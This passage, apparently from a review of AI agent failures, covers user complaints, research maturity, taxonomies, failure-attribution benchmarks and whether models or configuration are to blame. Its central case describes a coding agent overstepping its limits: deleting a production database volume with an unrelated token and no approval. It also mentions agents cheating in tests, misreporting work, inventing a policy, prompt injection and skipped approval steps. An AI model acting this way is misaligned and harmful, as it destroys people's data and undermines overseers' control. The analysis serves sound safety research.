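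The 79% figure overstates the problem. In most of the conversations the user sent only one message, so could not object later. Among longer conversations the figure was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. Failures were much rarer, and most were still invisible, but these were all single-message conversations too, so the result is weak evidence about whether today's users notice more. Some users who said nothing may also have noticed the failure and left. Even so, counting complaints is likely to miss a large share of failures.

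### What users do next

The survey also asked people how they had dealt with each failure or would deal with it. The most common lasting change, at 36%, was to the agent's instructions. People facing failures of autonomy were more likely to restrict what the agent could do without permission, and people whose agent had misreported its work tended to start checking that work by hand.

Rewriting the instructions takes little effort, but it relies on the agent to follow them, and more than a quarter of the Reddit complaints concern agents that did not follow an instruction, a plan or an expected procedure. Restrictions that the surrounding software enforces do not depend on the agent's compliance. Yet people who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to suggest restrictions than people who had experienced one. Perhaps restrictions are less appealing in daily work, where they cause more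 interruptions.

Severity ratings can understate how much work a failure causes. One participant discarded everything an agent had changed, redid the fix by hand, and from then on reviewed every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. The participant rated the failure "slightly serious" and was still somewhat likely to delegate similar work again.

### Which failures researchers study

Mittal and colleagues also compared users' experience with the research on each category. They looked for seven signs of an established field, such as a widely cited paper, a benchmark that other groups reuse, or a regular workshop, and found 214 examples across the 23 categories. Only 20 concerned an agent that acts for a user and is judged by that user's expectations.

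They then gave each category a maturity level from 0 to 3. A category scored 0 if all the work on it predated language models or ignored them, and 1 if some of it covered language models but none involved a delegating user. Levels 2 and 3 required work on delegated agents, and level 3 also required at least two of the following three: a workshop, a tutorial, and either a conference track or a journal issue.

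Failures that more people had experienced tended to have less mature research, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Of 17 people, 11 had experienced a system running on without progress, but the search found only three papers on reducing this failure, none of them about delegated agents. Researchers have not settled on a name for it and call it "infinite agentic loops", "semantic livelock" or "agent loops". Only one of 14 people had experienced exposed information, but research on it includes a seminal paper, benchmarks, a workshop and a conference track.

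The scoring exaggerates the mismatch. Unwarranted confidence, one of the most widely experienced failures, has 23 of the 214 examples, more than any other category. It is also the only category with a workshop, a tutorial and a dedicated track. It still scores 1 because none of that work involves a delegated agent. Researchers have studied it, but mostly in models that answer questions.

Research also should not simply follow users' experience, as Mittal and colleagues acknowledge. One leak of customers' names and addresses can do more harm than a great many stalled agents. The case for more work on stalled agents is that they seem common and are little studied, and it gets stronger as people leave agents to run for longer.

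## Whether the schemes agree and whether a failure has one location

The published schemes rest on different evidence and count different things. Classifying one event under several of them shows where they agree. A deletion at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 is a suitable event because its record covers the agent's actions, the tool it used and how people were affected.

### The PocketOS deletion

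PocketOS makes software that small rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he wrote a little over 30 hours afterwards.

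A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. It needed an API token to do this, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says nobody there knew it could also delete data.

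The agent sent one command to delete a volume, and Railway carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so the deletion removed both.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

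Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway's explanation that customers had 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made from its dashboard, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The fault was older than the PocketOS case. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that API deletions are immediate and permanent.

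The two companies describe the token differently. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says this token covered the whole account and accepts that customers need more help choosing a suitable scope. That suggests narrower tokens existed, though perhaps none that allowed only domain changes.

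Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls the reply a confession, but a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whatever caused its behaviour. The trace can confirm that the agent never opened Railway's documentation, but not that it made the guess it described. One of the rules the agent said it had broken forbids destructive commands to git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but not its wording.

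### The same deletion under five schemes

The table divides the deletion into five parts and gives the closest label for each in Microsoft's 2025 list, MAST, AgentRx, the 12 interaction modes from Carnegie Mellon, and MANDATE. The label choices are judgements, and another reader could defend different ones in several cells.

| Part of the event | Point of divergence | Microsoft | MAST | AgentRx | 12 interaction modes | MANDATE |
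|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides to delete a volume, which nobody requested | Interpretation and plan | Excessive agency | Disobeying the task description | Instructions or plan not followed | Boundary violation | Works outside the task |
| It assumes that the volume serves only staging | Interpretation and plan | Hallucination | Checking incompletely or not at all | Invented information | No label | No label |
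| It uses a token meant for web domains, which can also delete data | Action through tools | Incorrect permissions | No label | No label | Overextension of delegated authority | Bypasses a security control |
| The deletion goes ahead without anyone's approval | Checking and stopping | Excessive agency | Failing to ask for clarification | Instructions or plan not followed | No timely intervention | Takes a consequential step without asking |
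| The backups disappear with the data | Undoing | No label | No label | No label | No effective repair | No label |

In the first row, the labels from all five schemes cover the same behaviour, an agent going beyond its task, but the schemes group it differently. MAST classifies it under system design and MANDATE under adherence or autonomy, so a reader who saw only the group names might blame the developer in one case and the agent in the other.

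In the second row, AgentRx and MAST classify the same omission differently. The agent treated an unchecked belief as a fact, which can count as either inventing information or failing to check it. MAST also doesn't fit this case exactly, because it was designed for teams of agents and this agent should have consulted a person.

Only the interaction modes include a label for the lost backups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use PocketOS as an example of "no timely intervention", since nobody could have reacted in nine seconds. They also cite the lost backups to argue that undoing an action depends on what the action left intact. Railway recovered the data, so that second label fits less well, although the recovery came too late for Saturday's customers.

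The other columns have gaps mostly because of what each scheme's makers set out to count. MAST and AgentRx label what agents do in a trace. The trace shows that Railway accepted the command, but not that it should have delayed it. Mittal and colleagues deliberately left out problems with the underlying platform. An operator who used only one of these three schemes would therefore learn a lot about what the agent did but nothing about where to keep backups.

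Barke and colleagues estimated how often one such mismatch occurs by running their AgentRx program on 1,022 MAST traces. The program gave 7.6% of the traces a category that has no MAST counterpart. Four of the nine AgentRx categories have no counterpart: invalid tool calls, missing tools, blocked access and system faults. The 7.6% figure is approximate because, in Barke and colleagues' tests, the program chose the same category as human annotators in only about half to two-thirds of runs.

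Trained people can apply a single scheme's definitions fairly consistently. Kappa was 0.89 for AgentRx, at least 0.74 for each of the interaction modes, and 0.71 on average for the two researchers who labelled Reddit posts with MANDATE. However, two groups using different schemes could each reach a kappa of 0.9 and still give an operator different accounts of PocketOS.

### One critical step or several

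AgentRx assigns each failed run one critical step, the earliest failure from which the run does not recover. At PocketOS this was probably the deletion command, since the agent could have dropped its plan before sending it. If Railway's 48-hour delay had already covered the API, the agent could have reversed the same command, and the critical step would have been leaving the deletion in place. So the location of the failure depends partly on the tool, even when the agent behaves identically up to that point.

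A benchmark from March 2026, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, drops the assumption that each run has one such step. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, read 289 runs and independently marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. For each step, they gave a reason and described what the agent should have done instead. The researchers did not tell them what a correct run should look like.

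Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web faults a step in which they write code, while another analyst accepts the code and faults a later step. The benchmark keeps all the answers and ranks steps by how many experts chose them.

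The 56.1% figure is weaker evidence against a single critical step than it looks, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. An expert who marked ten steps and another who marked two might still have agreed on which step was worst.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Its annotators had to name one responsible agent and one decisive step in each of 220 failed runs. Before discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which works much like kappa), was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the difficult runs until they were unanimous, so the finished dataset does not show where they had disagreed.

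Both figures are lower than AgentRx's 0.89, but that number appears to describe agreement on the category of failure, not on the step. Two people can agree that an agent misread a tool's output while pointing to different messages, and choosing among nine categories is easier than choosing among dozens of steps. The cloud-service runs behind the 0.89 were also very short, with a median of three steps, while the two multi-agent systems in Chen and colleagues' collection averaged 20 and 29 calls to a model. And the AgentRx annotators had developed their categories on the same three sources.

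Chen and colleagues also ask annotators to consider whose job it was to catch a mistake. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Chen and colleagues locate the failure at the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. Barke and colleagues' definition points more naturally to the invention, because the run never recovered from it. Annotators could therefore follow the two sets of instructions correctly and name different agents.

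### Would correcting the step have saved the run?

Many researchers define the decisive step by a counterfactual test. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state it formally:

1. Take a failed run and choose a step *t*.
2. Replace the agent's action at *t* with a correct one that was possible at the time, and leave everything before it unchanged.
3. Run the system again from that point.
4. If the new run succeeds, *t* is a decisive error.

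The root cause is then the earliest decisive error:

*t*\* = min{*t* : correcting step *t* turns failure into success}

This gives a clear answer when a run contains one error. With two errors, it can identify both steps or neither, as two versions of Dana's refund show. She should receive £40, but in both versions the assistant first takes a price of £25 from an old record.

In the first version, the shop requires the assistant to compare every refund with the amount charged to the customer's card, and the assistant skips the comparison. In the second version, the shop has no such rule. Dana has supplied a new card, but the assistant sends the refund to her expired one.

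| What somebody corrects | Version 1: old price, skipped comparison | Version 2: old price, expired card |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Dana gets £25 | £25 goes to the expired card |
| Only the price | Dana gets £40 | £40 goes to the expired card |
| Only the second error | Dana gets £40 | Dana gets £25 |
| Both | Dana gets £40 | Dana gets £40 |

In version 1, either correction saves the run, so both steps are decisive. The earliest is the price, although the shop might reasonably care more about the skipped comparison, which would have caught other wrong amounts too. In version 2, neither correction is enough, so no step passes the test and there is no earliest one to choose.

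The second version assumes that the assistant repeats its later mistake. But Jin and colleagues' test reruns everything after the correction, and language models vary from run to run. If the assistant picks the wrong card half the time, about half the new runs will succeed after the price is corrected, so whether the test labels the price error "decisive" depends on chance. Repeating the test many times and reporting the share of runs that succeed after each correction would be more informative, but it would take much more computation.

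Most annotators and programs only predict how a run would go if the suspected step were corrected. Chen and colleagues re-ran systems with that step corrected, but watched only the next three steps. They had found that a correction often did not guarantee success over a longer run. Their check tests whether the agent behaves better for a while, which is a weaker condition than whether the correction makes the run succeed. Using it raised the share of correctly located steps from 30.3% to 33.3%.

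At PocketOS, any one of several corrections would have prevented the loss. The agent could have asked Crane before deleting anything. The token could have lacked the power to delete. Railway could have delayed the deletion, as it now does. Only the first is an action by the model, and Jin and colleagues consider only the model's actions as candidates. Their choice makes sense for debugging an agent, but it means the test can never place a failure in a token or a storage service.

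### How well models find the step

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers would like models to find the decisive step. The table compares the best exact-step accuracy from any version of AgentRx with that of a model given only the trace and the list of categories. In three settings, the best version added evidence from the rules the program checks along the way. For cloud faults, the best version added only a checklist of yes/no questions about each category.

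| Setting | Median steps per run | Model alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud faults | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Retail | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Web and files | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |

The highest figure is due in large part to the short runs, since a random guess would be right about a third of the time on a run of three steps. AgentRx helped most in retail, where the shop's written policy gave it definite rules to check.

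Later methods do better, at least on some collections. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first identifies which steps use information from earlier ones, then traces how a mistake spreads. In one example, agents have to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. A browsing agent retrieves a correct table at step 12, another agent overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. DeFA correctly selects step 16 as the source of the error.

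On Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of cases, compared with 38.6% for AgentRx using the same model. It came within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of cases, which may be enough for a developer who plans to read that part of the trace anyway.

DeFA reached 80.3% on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer collection, and a model that simply read each whole trace reached 69.7%. Models may do better on this collection because its errors were inserted deliberately, so the failures usually have a known origin. The scoring is also more forgiving, since some runs have several accepted answers and matching any of them counts.

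Stronger models alone have not solved the problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models the question directly, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models were right 43% to 52% of the time on Who&When's shorter runs, which average nine steps, and 25% to 39% of the time on the longer ones, which average 29. The percentages for the longer runs are consistent with a test set of only 28, so Opus 4.8's slight lead over Opus 5 there is a difference of one run.

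Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of several smaller open models, and it usually located the failing step better than the model's own answer did. For one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model itself was right on 14.3% with the best way of asking. Some of the shortfall may therefore arise when a model turns what it has processed into an answer.

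Missing records also make it harder to find where a failure began. When Chen and colleagues removed the instructions and messages each agent had received, leaving only what the agents wrote, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. An operator who wants to know where failures begin should probably store those inputs before buying a better diagnostic tool.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that different models disagreed more about which steps failed than repeated runs of one model did. Combining three models from different families produced rankings closer to the experts'. On human-designed teams of agents, the score rose from 0.44 for the best single model to 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match and a random ranking scores 0.13.

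*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that models seemed poor at failure attribution only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. This is partly right, because those benchmarks can mark a prediction wrong even if one expert would endorse it. But a ranking score gives partial credit, so it cannot be compared directly with exact-step accuracy, and a score of 0.50 is still far from matching the experts' ranking.

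### The model or its configuration

People also disagree about where a failure lies when they assign blame. Some blame the configuration, meaning the permissions, approval steps and means of undoing an action. Others blame the model, arguing that a better one would not have tried to delete the volume.

Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that failed, and Railway for its design. He leaves the question of the model's responsibility for another post. Nearly all the changes he asks for are to configuration: a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited by operation and environment, and backups stored away from the original data. He argues that an instruction to a model is only "advisory", so something else has to enforce it.

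Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue more generally that the same model can fail differently on the same task, because whoever deploys an agent decides how much it does between points of human involvement. Their incidents illustrate this but cannot prove it, because no two involve the same model and task and differ only in configuration.

The comparison of coding products comes closer, because the same Claude model overstepped far more often in Claude Code than in OpenHands. *MAESTRO* offers indirect support. Across 12 multi-agent systems, the way the agents were organised often affected cost, reproducibility and the trade-off between cost, speed and accuracy more than the choice of model did. But those measures are not failures of the kind Crane suffered.

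The evidence for blaming the model comes from tests that change only the model and keep the configuration fixed. In Gray Swan's tests, rates of cheating differed greatly between models, and prompt injection succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 than against its predecessor. Newer agents also broke fewer constraints in the study of agent reliability. At least some failures become less common as models improve.

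Other failures have not shrunk so clearly. In the tests built from 44 documented cases of overstepping, agents that completed more tasks did not overstep less. On the sepsis task, the strongest Claude model lost the most safety when it worked in a team. Crane answers the objection that he should have used a better model by saying that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship. His case shows that a leading model could fail this way in April 2026, but not how often later models would.

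Both sides can be right, because the number of permanent losses depends on two probabilities. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *p* the chance that an agent wrongly tries to delete live data, and *q* the chance that the attempt causes a permanent loss. The expected number of losses is

*N* × *p* × *q*

Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and wrongly try to delete a database in one of every 100,000. If nothing stops the deletions or reverses them, ten databases are lost. A model that makes a tenth as many attempts reduces this to one. So does a 48-hour delay that lets somebody rescue nine databases in ten. Doing both reduces the expected losses to 0.1. In practice the two are not independent, because an operator who trusts a better model may remove approval steps or give it wider access, which raises *q* as *p* falls.

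The case for configuration is stronger for irreversible actions. A token without permission to delete volumes prevents deletion whatever the model tries to do, while even a very careful model could still cause a disaster. Approval steps are less dependable than such restrictions. As Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out, an agent can skip them or inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, and people can get into the habit of approving everything.

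Preventing false answers has to rely more on better models, better sources and a readiness to say "I don't know" than on limiting permissions. To invent a policy, Cursor's support bot needed only the ability to reply to email, which an operator could not withdraw without closing the service.

### Why the frequencies clash

PocketOS was a case of scope creep, which appears in traces, incident reports and users' complaints. The published shares look contradictory:

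| Evidence | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traces (AgentRx) | Failed runs in which the critical failure was doing more or less than the instructions or plan required | 18% to 33%, depending on the setting |
| Incident reports (12 interaction modes) | Incidents that include a boundary violation | 38% |
| Users' complaints (MANDATE) | Reported failures in which the agent worked outside the task or took a consequential step without asking | 11.7% |

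First, the definitions differ. AgentRx puts doing too much in the same category as doing too little, so an agent that skipped a required step is counted with one that deleted a database. The boundary violations include cases of bias, such as the altered headshot. MANDATE's two categories are the closest to scope creep in the strict sense, and they give the lowest figure.

The shares also have different denominators. In MANDATE, scope creep accounts for 11.7% of 6,623 reported failures, or about 775. Those failures came from 163,487 posts, so at most 0.5% of posts describe scope creep that the classifier detected. Neither percentage measures how likely an agent is to overstep on a given task.

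Even with one definition and one denominator, the three kinds of evidence would select different cases, so their rates would differ even if every count were correct. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks and overstep in 100 of them, a true rate of 10%. They finish the job in 90 of those 100 tasks and fail in the other 10. Another 150 tasks fail for unrelated reasons. Among the 160 failed runs, 10 involve overstepping, or about 6%. If users complain about 20 of the oversteps and 100 of the other failures, oversteps make up about 17% of complaints. If journalists report two cases, one in which an agent overstepped by deleting a database and one in which an agent gave a false answer, oversteps make up 50% of the reported cases.

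The 90 successful tasks matter most for understanding scope creep. A study of failed runs leaves them out, newspapers have little reason to cover them, and users may not mention them online.

Controlled tests avoid this selection because researchers check every run, including successful ones. But the researchers also choose the tasks, and may choose ones that invite overstepping, as Zhang and colleagues did. To estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, someone would need to take a random sample of everyday tasks, including successful ones, and ask the users what they meant to authorise.
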